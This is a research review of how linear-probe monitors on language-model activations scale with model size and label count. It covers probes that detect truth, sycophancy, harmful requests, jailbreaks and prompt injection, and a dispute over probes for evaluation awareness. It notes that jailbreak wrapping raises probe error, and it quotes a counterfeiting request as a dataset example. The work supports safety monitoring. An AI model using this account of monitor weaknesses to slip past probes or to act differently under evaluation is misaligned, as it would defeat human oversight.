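Liu and colleagues looked for strong superposition in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features and used each token's row in the final output matrix as its direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/width. After they subtracted the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, the rest fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1.

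This is suggestive, but random directions would also have squared overlaps of 1/width. Depth and parameter count grow with width in these families, so the fall in loss may have other causes. Tokens are also a special kind of feature, and the test does not show how a middle layer stores a concept such as truth.

Sarkar and Deka isolated width better. They trained five copies to imitate Pythia-410M's predictions. Each copy had the original's 24 layers, but their widths ranged from 128 to the original's 1,024. The remaining gap from the original's predictions fell steadily with width, from 1.32 nats (a unit of information) per token to 0.59. They theorize that a narrow copy keeps the features with the highest average squared activation, which reflects both how often and how strongly a feature activates, and drops the rest. They estimate that the narrowest copy has room for 3,446 features and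 drops about 25,200.

The predicted losses fit the measured ones closely, with an R² of 0.993, but the fit uses two adjustable parameters and only five data points. The copy as wide as the original still had a gap of 0.59, so something other than width accounts for much of the total. The feature count is also uncertain, because the autoencoder's dictionary had only 32,768 entries and a larger one might have found more features.

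Then they trained linear probes for six broad properties and found that cutting the width eightfold had almost no effect on accuracy. Between the original and the narrowest copy, accuracy went from 99.4% to 98.9% for French text, from 96.5% to 94.1% for sports, and from 84.0% to 86.9% for code. This is consistent with the theory, since such properties are common and each probably involves many features. The probes also averaged activations over the whole text, which reduces noise. But they did not probe the fine-grained features that the narrow copies were supposed to have lost.

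None of these experiments probes features of known frequency in language models that differ only in width. The general geometry has some support, but the claim that a linear probe cannot read rare concepts in narrow models is still a prediction.

### Why more dimensions can make a probe worse

Superposition theory concerns what a probe could read with the best possible weights. In practice, we have to estimate a probe's weights from labels, and each extra dimension adds another weight to estimate. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) derives exact errors for a simplified version of this problem.

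In their model, pretraining means finding the m directions of greatest variance in a set of unlabelled inputs. Probing means fitting a linear regression to labelled examples using only those m directions. The inputs vary equally in every direction except one, which has extra variance and may or may not align with the task. Keeping too few directions can lose part of the signal. Keeping more makes the estimated weights noisier, and for L labels this part of the error is proportional to

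m / (L − m) when m is less than L

L / (m − L) when m is greater than L

With 1,000 labels, the factor is 0.11 for 100 directions, 1 for 500 and 9 for 900. It peaks when the number of directions equals the number of labels, then falls to 0.14 at 8,192 directions. Past the peak, missing signal becomes the larger source of error, because 1,000 examples cannot determine 8,192 weights. The usual penalty on large weights lowers the peak.

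The best number of directions depends on both kinds of data:

| Pretraining data | Probe labels | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| scarce | scarce | keep nearly all directions, since pretraining has not identified the useful ones |
| plentiful | scarce | keep few |
| any amount | plentiful | keep nearly all, since the labels can determine the weights |

Njaradi and colleagues checked the pattern on Pythia models, using checkpoints as a stand-in for the amount of pretraining data and a sentiment task for the labels. With 2,000 labels, probes on later checkpoints did best with fewer directions. With many more labels, keeping all directions was best. At about 100 labels, the best number of directions was high again, which doesn't fit the pattern. The researchers attribute this to weak alignment between sentiment and the directions of greatest variance. Across nine language tasks and two model sizes,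 70 million and 410 million parameters, the results did not depend consistently on size.

In this theory, "size" means the number of directions the researcher keeps, not the model's width. A wide model can still suit a probe with few labels if its activations vary mainly along a few useful directions, and the researcher can discard the rest. If the researcher keeps every direction, a wider model could have a lower error floor but still give a worse probe at fifty labels.

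### Encodings that one direction misses

The arithmetic so far assumes one direction per feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue that some features need several. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Their examples include circular representations of the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Each circle lies in a plane, so the encoding is linear in the sense that it occupies a small flat subspace, but no single direction captures it.

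How well a linear probe works depends on which classes it has to separate. Suppose the days of the week are seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Along the direction of Wednesday, Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday 0.62, Monday and Friday −0.22, and the weekend days −0.90. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Wednesday perfectly from the other days, and another linear probe can do the same for Saturday and Sunday together. But no linear probe can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days with an AUROC above 0.67. Two linear readouts, one for each coordinate, recover a day's full position on the circle.

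A real activation has many more dimensions than the plane. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe can match any labelling of seven points in general position once they span six dimensions. A failure like the one above would therefore occur only if the layer stored little else about the day besides the circle.

The circle of weekdays is probably not continuous either. Engels and colleagues had found that adding a time of day moves the activation towards the previous or next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, while moving it along a direction outside the weekday plane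 changed the prediction by one to two hours. The weekdays look more like seven separate states, with the time of day stored elsewhere. A linear probe suits that arrangement well because it can read each day separately and the hour along another direction.

The shape of an encoding may depend on width and frequency. In Prieto and colleagues' word network, the months form a circle at small widths because neighbouring months often occur in the same passages. As width grows, the months' directions approach right angles to one another and the circle disappears, while the Roman numerals keep their ordered arrangement up to larger widths.

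Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, show a more extreme change with width. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reports that networks with 48 or 64 hidden units stored each item of a sequence at a different magnitude, in layers like those of an onion. Any straight direction cuts across several layers, so a linear probe cannot isolate one item. Networks with 128 to 1,024 units stored the items in separate linear subspaces. A linear probe would therefore perform much better at 128 units than at 64, even though the smaller networks also stored the sequence. It is unknown whether narrow language models encode anything this way, but comparing linear and non-linear probes at each width could show whether they do.

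## Model size and the lowest error a probe can reach

Linear probes tend to work better on larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark found this when they used probes to read places and dates from Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Three models are enough to show that the error falls with size, but too few to measure how fast. Wu and Wei measured the rate on 20 base models from five families, with six tasks and up to a million probe labels.

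### Six datasets and two probes

A task can reveal a size trend only if probes on small models leave room for improvement, and on public safety datasets they often don't. Wu and Wei tried 26 such datasets. On 14 of them, they could also score a classifier that uses no language model, only which words and two-word phrases a text contains. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. With 32 labels, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.90 on seven of the 14.

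They therefore built their own datasets from minimal pairs.

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | What the probe has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | the last part of a factual statement | a false statement |
| Sycophancy | the claim a user makes | agreement with a false claim |
| Policy violation | the policy clause shown with some content | content that breaks the clause |
| General harm | a few words of a request | a harmful request |
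| Jailbreak | the same words, inside a prompt that pushes the model to comply | a harmful request |
| Prompt injection | the same words, inside an email, web page or tool output | a harmful instruction |

Anthropic's model Claude wrote the harm pairs, starting from public collections of harmful requests. One harmful request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". The median pair differs in seven words.

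Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on every model. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activation at the end of the prompt. The CC++ probe, named after the Constitutional Classifiers++ system, scores each token with a linear function of the activations from all layers. It smooths these scores along the text and keeps the highest. On Qwen2.5-7B, CC++ has 100,352 weights and the last-token probe has 3,584.

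### A power law in model size

With a million labels, the CC++ probe's error on truth falls from 0.18 for the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the 72B model. If both axes are logarithmic, the seven models lie close to a straight line, so the error follows a power law:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the fitted error at 1 billion parameters, and α sets how steeply the error falls as N grows. The fit gives A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, and every model's error is within 0.012 of the fitted line. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, so halving the error takes a model about 25 times as large.

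Wu and Wei use the error at a million labels as the error floor. The smallest model's error was still falling, from 0.20 at about 310,000 labels to 0.18 at a million, so its true floor is probably a little lower. That would make the line slightly less steep.

The same form fits the other four families, with different slopes. The table shows the factor by which each doubling of model size multiplies the error on truth.

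| Family | Models | Largest ÷ smallest | CC++ | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Taken at face value, these slopes mean that halving the CC++ error takes a model 5.5 times as large in Qwen3.5 and nearly 800 times as large in Ministral-3. But a slope fitted to two or three similar sizes is very uncertain. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and in one pair the larger model had the higher error. Runs of four neighbouring models, which span a factor of 10 to 15 in size, gave 0.17 to 0.25. The CC++ slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are within the range of Qwen2.5 runs with a similar span, so they may not really differ from Qwen2.5's. The Qwen3.5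 and Gemma-4 slopes are steeper than any comparable Qwen2.5 run.

Slopes also vary by task. These are the slopes for CC++ on Qwen2.5, with the errors that the fitted line gives for the smallest and largest models in the family.

| Task | α | Fitted error at 0.5B | Fitted error at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Sycophancy | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Truth | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
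| Jailbreak | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Prompt injection | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Policy violation | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

General harm and jailbreak use the same kind of requests. Wrapping a request in a jailbreak prompt roughly triples the probe's error for the 0.5B model and multiplies it by about seven for the 72B model, so the larger model's relative advantage is smaller on jailbreak requests.

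In all 30 combinations of task and model family, the error of both probes falls as model size increases. The trend is weakest for policy violation, where doubling the model size lowers the CC++ error by less than 3% in Gemma-4. Wu and Wei suspect that this dataset has noisier labels because they come from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and judgements by language models. Noisy labels would make the measured error fall more slowly than the true error. If 5% of the labels in a balanced test set were wrong at random, halving a probe's true error from 0.10 to 0.05 would lower its measured error from 0.14 to 0.095, a drop of only about a third.

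The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be counted as its total parameters or as the active parameters it uses for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. Its last-token error on truth is 0.044. The law for ordinary Qwen3.5 models predicts an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the model's error corresponds to a size closer to its total count than to its active count, and the same is true of a similar Gemma-4 model.

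### Forecasting the next model

A power law is useful for planning if it can predict the error of a model that nobody has probed yet. To test this, Wu and Wei fitted the law to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. Of 72 predictions, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. When they instead extended a straight line of error against the logarithm of size through the two largest models in the fit, 54% of predictions were within 0.02.

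But a prediction error of 0.02 is large when the value being predicted is 0.06. The law's predictions were off by a median of 19%. Assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last one was off by a median of only 26%, because neighbouring sizes often differ little. The law was within 25% of the measured value in 72% of cases, against 49% for the no-change assumption. The 95% interval for this advantage runs from 8 to 39 percentage points, so the law is better, but perhaps not by much.

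The law's advantage is clearer across larger gaps in model size. Based on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B, it predicted the errors at 32B and 72B to within 0.02 in 68% of 22 cases, compared with 23% for assuming no change. A power law drawn through only the 1.5B and 3B models was that accurate in 59% of cases, and a straight line in the error itself in 14%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from assuming a power-law shape.

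### Why the floor is higher in small models

Wu and Wei express the law in terms of parameter count, but hidden width predicts the error about as well. To compare the two measures across model families, they fitted the errors of all models but one and predicted the error of the one left out. Over the six tasks, the CC++ predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.24 with either measure, and by a factor of 1.34 with the number of layers. For truth alone, width did slightly better than parameter count.

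Three pairs of models in the study have the same number of layers but different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B. The larger model in each pair had about 30% lower CC++ error on average across the six tasks, as the law predicts from their parameter counts. The improvement therefore doesn't require more layers.

Width can't be the whole explanation either, because results differ between Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, which are equally wide. On prompt injection, CC++ reached an error of 0.05 on the 32B model with about 530,000 labels, and did not reach it on the 14B model with a million. On truth, the 32B model needed fewer labels to reach 0.10, but more to reach 0.15 or 0.20. (The comparison is not clean, because CC++ reads every layer and so has more weights on the 32B model.)

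If truth were a single feature of fixed strength, superposition theory would predict a much steeper fall in error, because interference would cause almost no error in the widest model. The actual decline may be slower because some facts are readable in narrow models and others only in wide ones. This is a guess, because Wu and Wei did not measure how often each fact occurred in the models' training data.

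Part of the minimum error is due to the probe. With a million labels, the last-token probe's error on truth is 0.08 higher than CC++'s on the 0.5B model, but less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models. The small model's activations evidently contain information about truth that is missing from the last token's activation at a single layer, or at least isn't in linear form there. A more flexible probe on the same activation does not recover it. When Wu and Wei added a hidden layer of 16, 64 or 256 units to the last-token probe, the average AUROC over 13 models changed by less than 0.005.

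The lowest error probes reach on truth also includes errors they make because they don't transfer fully to new kinds of statements. Wu and Wei split the dataset by relation, so a probe might train on statements about birthplaces and be tested on statements about marriages. If a model represents falsehood slightly differently for each relation, the probe's error will be higher than if it had trained on every relation. The split makes the test harder, but in two of the test relations, spelling gives away the answer. For given names, a classifier that sees only the text of the statement reaches an AUROC of 0.85.

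A simpler reason for a high floor is that the model may not have learned the facts. Wu and Wei sampled people and things from every level of fame, so many of the statements are obscure. Suppose a model has learned a share k of the facts, and the probe ranks true statements about learned facts highest, false ones lowest, and statements about unlearned facts in between. The ranking is then random only between two statements about unlearned facts, so the probe's error is (1 − k)²/2. An error of 0.18 would mean that the 0.5B model has learned 40% of the facts, and an error of 0.056 would mean that the 72B model has learned 67%.

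Real statements are harder to divide this way. One false statement is that A. Boovaraghamoorthy, a member of an Indian regional party, belonged to the Nazi party. A probe could classify this as false because the name and the party don't fit together, even if the model had no information about the man.

The sycophancy dataset partly tests whether probes have high error on truth in small models because those models haven't learned the facts. Wu and Wei kept a fact only if Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the post-trained version of the smallest model, accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. If unlearned facts were the main cause, this filter should have flattened the size trend. Instead, the trend is steeper, with an α of 0.41 compared with 0.22 on truth. The fitted error on sycophancy is only slightly lower than on truth at 0.5B, but about a third as large at 72B.

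The filter is too weak to show that small models know these facts in a form that probes can't read. Only about 12% of the truth pairs passed, and a judge that answered yes or no at random would have passed 25%. Many of the facts that passed may be lucky guesses, or cases in which the false statement was implausible. The filter may also have removed obscure facts that even the 72B model doesn't know, which would explain why that model's error fell so much. The format also changed, from bare statements to conversations in ten styles. A better test would run the original truth task on the filtered facts alone.

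### Other concepts

Grammar is a useful comparison because it does not depend on obscure facts. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained difference-of-means probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on 67 datasets, each covering one kind of grammatical contrast. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% for the smallest model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

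In a second experiment, Li and Kim trained a probe on each of 40 datasets and tested it on all 40. Model size accounted for 59.0% of the variation in success between models when the probe read the end of the sentence, and 51.5% when it read the word where the sentence becomes ungrammatical. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest success rate at the end of the sentence, 94.38%, although the study included larger models.

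These results may exaggerate the effect of size, because Li and Kim always probed the final layer. Wu and Wei found that the final layer was never the best for reading truth, and that using it raised the error more in small models. Switching to the best layer lowered the error by 0.084 on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model and by 0.018 on the 72B model. If grammar behaves similarly, a study that chose the best layer would find a smaller effect of size.

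Li and Kim also have evidence that a probe can miss grammatical distinctions reflected in a model's outputs. Using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they compared how often each model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability with how often the probe ranked it higher. All 25 models beat chance on the probability measure. The probe's score was up to 13.4 percentage points lower than the probability score, mostly in small models, and up to 6.9 points higher in larger ones.

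*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more abrupt change with size for "functional metacognition", meaning internal signals about a model's own situation. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts with the same question and different framings. For example, one framing warns that the answer will be scored for correctness, and the other presents it as a casual question from a friend. They tested six such contrasts with 200 pairs each. The best-layer probes had a mean accuracy of 0.63 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.85 for the 14B model, and 1.00 for the 30B and 235B models. Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion parameters, reached only 0.74.

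Li and colleagues call this a phase transition at around 10 billion parameters, but they tested no model between 0.6B and 14B, so their results fit a gradual rise equally well. The number of labels could also explain part of the gap, because each probe trained on 320 examples. For truth, Wu and Wei's last-token probe reached its half-way point at about 1,800 labels on a 0.5B model and 65 on a 14B model. If metacognition is similar, the probe on the 0.6B model was still far from the lowest error it could reach with more labels.

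It is also doubtful that all six contrasts measure self-related states. In the 30B model, a probe distinguished "answer immediately" from "take your time" with perfect accuracy after the first layer. At such an early layer, the probe was probably detecting the wording of the instruction.

Model size can affect how well a probe reads the same information differently at different tokens. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for properties such as a word's last letter. They probed the word's own tokens in a sentence that didn't ask about its spelling, and the final token of a prompt that asked for the property. To count only what the model contributed, they subtracted the accuracy of simple predictors that use the word's length and the letters it contains.

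At the word's own tokens, probe accuracy did not reliably increase with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.47 for the last letter (not statistically significant) and close to zero for the most frequent letter. At the end of the question, accuracy did increase with size, with correlations of 0.73 for the last letter and 0.72 for the most frequent letter. The increase came from the later layers; in the first quarter of the network, probes for the last letter were about 75% accurate at every size.

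In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, a probe could read the last letter better at the word (0.31 above the simple predictors) than at the end of the question (0.26). In Phi-4 (14B), the largest, it could read the letter better at the end of the question (0.43) than at the word (0.34).

This is evidence that wider activations alone don't explain the size trends. A model's activations have the same width at every token, so if extra dimensions made everything easier to separate, probes at the word's own tokens should have improved as well. About 70% of the spelling information there was in the token's initial vector, before the first layer. Size seems to help mainly with what the model does in response to the question. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the later layers compute the answer, combine information from several tokens, or convert information into a form that a linear probe can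 read.

Size has much less effect on how well probes read a problem's difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict difficulty ratings for competition mathematics, programming and school mathematics problems. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which is 1 when the two rankings match, and fitted a power law to its distance from 1.

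| Problems | Source of the ratings | Best correlation | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | human results | 0.81 | 0.066 |
| Competition mathematics | human results | 0.88 | 0.045 |
| School mathematics | language models' results | 0.58 | 0.020 |

For competition mathematics, doubling model size closes about 3% of the remaining distance. Size explained 40% of the variation between models in the logarithm of that distance for competition mathematics, and 12% for school mathematics. These exponents are not directly comparable with Wu and Wei's, because rank correlation and AUROC measure different things. The fits also pool general models with versions specialised for mathematics or code, which adds scatter unrelated to size. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that ratings based on language models' results are noisy. This noise could explain the flat trend in school mathematics, as label noise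 could for policy violation.

### The dispute over evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) concluded from 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters that evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish tests from real use, follows a power law in model size. For each model, Chaudhary and colleagues used 203 synthetic pairs of prompts to compute a difference-of-means direction at every layer. They then used each direction to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models can infer about their own circumstances, and kept the best layer. If probes for evaluation awareness did improve smoothly with size, researchers could forecast how evaluation-aware future models will be.

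Manek repeated the procedure with the same benchmark prompts and more sizes per family, and found no such law.

| Model | Highest AUROC | Best layer, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
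| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.025, so the difference between Qwen2.5-14B and 32B could be due to chance. The drop from 3B to 7B and the steady fall in Gemma 2 are less likely to be due to chance.

The two studies use slightly different measures. Chaudhary and colleagues use the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 counts as much as one with 0.8. But at 0.2 the sign is reversed, so the direction from the synthetic pairs usually ranks real use as more test-like than tests. Manek reports the highest AUROC, so a reversed layer would not count. If larger models have more strongly reversed layers, the same activations could produce scores that rise with model size by one measure and fall by the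 other.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested six newer models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found AUROCs below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, which means probes at those layers tended to rank the two classes in reverse. The best layer in every model still had an AUROC above 0.7.

Distance from 0.5 also can't exceed 0.5, whereas a rising power law has no upper limit, so the law would have to break down at some model size. Probe error doesn't have this problem because it can keep shrinking towards zero. Chaudhary and colleagues support their law with a scatter plot and a smoothed trend line, but give no exponent or measure of fit.

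They also left Qwen out of the main analysis because of its unusual pattern across layers and earlier reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training. In their appendix, the Qwen models do not show the expected increase with size. Excluding a family that contradicts the trend makes the trend look more general than it is. They also applied the criterion unevenly, keeping Gemma-3-27B even though they noted that it had an early peak much like that of Qwen2.5-32B.

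Manek tested whether the models had memorised this benchmark. Given the first 60% of a question, no model reproduced much of the rest. The benchmark's text was also less predictable to the models than similar questions from the same collection. These checks make simple memorisation unlikely, but they can't rule out that the models' training data included text about AI testing in general.

A further weakness is the small number of sizes per family. Chaudhary and colleagues identify five Gemma-3 models, two from Phi-3, two from Llama-3.1 and one from GPT-OSS. Only Gemma-3 has enough sizes to show a trend within a family, and its largest model was an outlier. Wu and Wei's exercise with neighbouring Qwen2.5 models shows that a slope from two sizes can establish little. The same caution applies to Manek's results for Llama 3.2 and, to a lesser extent, Gemma 2.

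Manek finds that the best layer to probe is near the end of the network in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B, but at the very start in the 14B and 32B models. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available from early layers.

The position of the best layer suggests a simpler explanation. A depth share of 0.02 in the 48-layer 14B model corresponds to the first layer, and Manek read each activation before the layer processed it, when it was still the token's initial vector. Manek then averaged the scores over the prompt, so the result depended only on which tokens the prompt contained and how often. The best probe on the 14B model therefore probably relied only on word counts, and its AUROC of 0.754 is weak evidence that the model recognises a test.

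In Wu and Wei's results, the best layer for probing truth stays between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at every Qwen2.5 size. A probe on the first layer performs close to chance.

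## The number of labels given to the probe

Whether the CC++ probe reads truth better on Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-32B depends on the number of labels. With 3,162 labels, its error is below 0.20 on the 14B model and above 0.20 on the 32B model. With 10,000 labels, it does better on the 32B model, the only one of the two where its error is below 0.10.

A probe's error at a given number of labels depends on both its floor and how fast it learns. Suppose the probes for two models both have an error of 0.30 at 100 labels. The first could have a floor of 0.10 and a half-way point of 100 labels, and the second a floor of 0.28 and a half-way point of 10 labels. On the learning curve described below, 10,000 labels would reduce the first probe's error to 0.10 and the second's only to 0.28.

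### The label law

Wu and Wei separated floor from speed by training each probe at ten label counts, from 32 to a million. On truth, the CC++ probe's error starts near 0.5 for every Qwen2.5 model and levels off near the floor E(N), which falls as a power law in model size. They therefore wrote the error as the floor plus whatever remains of the distance between 0.5 and the floor:

E = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × share of the distance remaining

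Of the six standard learning-curve functions tried for the remaining share, four have one constant per model. The best of these four was D₀/(D + D₀), where D is the number of labels. Its typical error was 0.017, against 0.028 for the next best. The constant D₀ is the half-way point, because the remaining share is one half when D equals D₀. Reducing the remaining share to 10% takes 9D₀ labels, and reducing it to 1% takes 99D₀.

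The half-way point falls as models grow. On logarithmic axes its slope against parameter count is −0.51, with a standard error of 0.15, so Wu and Wei set D₀ = B/√N. Substituting this and multiplying top and bottom by √N gives the label law:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

N is in billions of parameters, and B is about 3,400 for the CC++ probe on truth in Qwen2.5. One constant replaces seven half-way points, but the typical error rises to 0.030 and the largest to 0.115.

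| Model | Half-way point, CC++ | Law's value, 3,400/√N | Half-way point, last-token | Labels for CC++ to reach an error of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,177 | 4,900 | 1,788 | over 1 million |
| 1.5B | 2,036 | 2,700 | 395 | 200,000 |
| 3B | 975 | 1,900 | 127 | 8,500 |
| 7B | 2,132 | 1,200 | 99 | 16,000 |
| 14B | 846 | 880 | 65 | 3,700 |
| 32B | 1,356 | 590 | 63 | 6,800 |
| 72B | 243 | 400 | 15 | 790 |

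The fitted half-way points do not fall steadily as model size increases, and the law's value is about half the fitted one at 7B and less than half at 32B. The last-token probe's half-way point of 15 labels at 72B is an extrapolation, since the smallest label count tested was 32. Each half-way point is also relative to that probe's own floor. On the 0.5B model, the last-token probe needs fewer labels than CC++ to get half-way to its floor, but that floor is near 0.26, compared with 0.18 for CC++.

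### Why labels cannot replace size

The 0.5B model has 0.49 billion parameters, so √N is 0.70, and the size law puts its floor at 0.17. With 10,000 labels, the label law gives

E = 0.17 + 0.33 × 3,400 / (3,400 + 7,000) = 0.28

For the 7B model, √N is 2.76 and the floor is 0.095, so

E = 0.095 + 0.405 × 3,400 / (3,400 + 27,600) = 0.14

Both figures are probably too low. Replacing the law's value with each model's own half-way point raises them to 0.32 and 0.17, and the 7B model's measured error at 10,000 labels is indeed between 0.15 and 0.20.

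In the law, labels and size affect the remaining share only through the product D√N, so more labels can make up for a smaller model's slower learning. The 7B model is 15.6 times as large as the 0.5B model, and the square root of 15.6 is about 3.9, so the 0.5B model needs 39,000 labels to get as far along its curve as the 7B model does with 10,000. Both have then covered 89% of the distance to their floors, but the 0.5B model's predicted error is 0.21, still well above the 7B model's 0.14. The extra labels close the part of the original gap caused by slower learning, which is about half. The rest remains because the 0.5B model has a higher floor, and even a million labels only bring its predicted error down to 0.18.

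The size law predicts well which errors a probe cannot reach. Wu and Wei checked targets of 0.15 and 0.10 on six tasks and seven models, and the predicted floor correctly predicted whether a million labels would be enough in 80 of 84 cases. The label law predicts much less accurately how many labels are needed to reach a target close to the floor, because the curve is nearly flat there. It implies that the 0.5B model needs about 51,000 labels to reach an error of 0.20 on truth, but the measured number is 310,000.

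### How well the square root holds up

The square root is an empirical fit to Qwen2.5. When Wu and Wei let the exponent vary, so that D₀ = B/Nᶜ, they got very different values of c for truth in other model families.

| Family | c, CC++ | c, last-token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.64 | 1.48 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.11 | 1.40 |

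A model ten times as large needs 77% fewer labels to get half-way when c is 0.64, but only 22% fewer when c is 0.11. On the other five tasks with Qwen2.5, c for CC++ ranges from 0.12 to 0.40. These exponents are uncertain because every family except Qwen2.5 has at most four sizes. Still, so many are below 0.5 that the square root seems to overstate the benefit of size in most of the CC++ settings.

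The square root is still a reasonable compromise. When all five families share a single exponent, the fitted value for CC++ is 0.47, which fits no better than 0.5. Leaving size out of the label term raises the typical error from 0.023 to 0.033. In six tests on data left out of the fit, a free exponent beat the square root only once, by four percentage points.

Some tasks also need a steepness constant g, which turns the remaining share into

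Bᵍ / (Bᵍ + (D√N)ᵍ)

With g = 1 this is the original law. A smaller g stretches the curve on both sides of the half-way point without moving that point. For Qwen2.5, the last-token probe on truth has g = 0.61, so going from half the distance to 90% of it takes about 37 times as many labels instead of nine. For CC++, adding g makes little difference on most tasks, but on general harm and prompt injection g is about 0.4, and fixing it at 1 roughly triples the law's typical error. On general harm, the 3B model needs 1,400 labels to reach an error of 0.10 and 28,000 to reach 0.05.

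Larger models need fewer labels, which is surprising because their probes have more weights to estimate. From 0.5B to 72B, the number of CC++ weights grows from 21,504 to 655,360, while the half-way point falls by a factor of 34. Njaradi and colleagues' theory of probing allowed for the opposite result, in which extra directions make a probe worse when labels are scarce.

Superposition is a possible explanation. Suppose k other features are active along random directions in a model of width d. A difference-of-means probe trained on D labels will pick up some of their interference by accident. On a new example, this adds noise with a variance proportional to k²/(D × d), so doubling the width reduces the noise as much as doubling the labels. In Njaradi and colleagues' model, every added direction varies as much as the others, whereas here a fixed amount of interference is spread over more directions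 as width grows. Wu and Wei's data are compatible with this explanation. When they replaced parameter count with hidden width, the fit was almost as good, and the half-way point was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.93. But the calculation assumes that k stays the same as models grow, and nobody has tested it as an explanation of the label law.

### Concept and coverage

In Wu and Wei's results, the task affects the half-way point more than model size does. For CC++ on Qwen2.5, B ranges from 111 on prompt injection to 3,427 on truth, a factor of 31, whereas going from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters changes √N by a factor of 12. The half-way point also varies by model family. At 8 billion parameters, the law puts it at about 140 labels on truth for Qwen3.5 and 1,200 for Qwen2.5.

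*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) found that the choice of model had even less effect on the number of labels needed. The study used four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction, and tested them on 14 separate datasets. Checkervarty used each learning curve to estimate a "half-gain size", which is roughly the number of conversations needed for half of the probe's total improvement. On the 27B model, the median was 22 conversations for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following. Across all four models, the test dataset explained 42–45% of the variation in the logarithm of the half-gain size, mostly because the datasets tested different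 concepts. The choice of model explained 1–2%.

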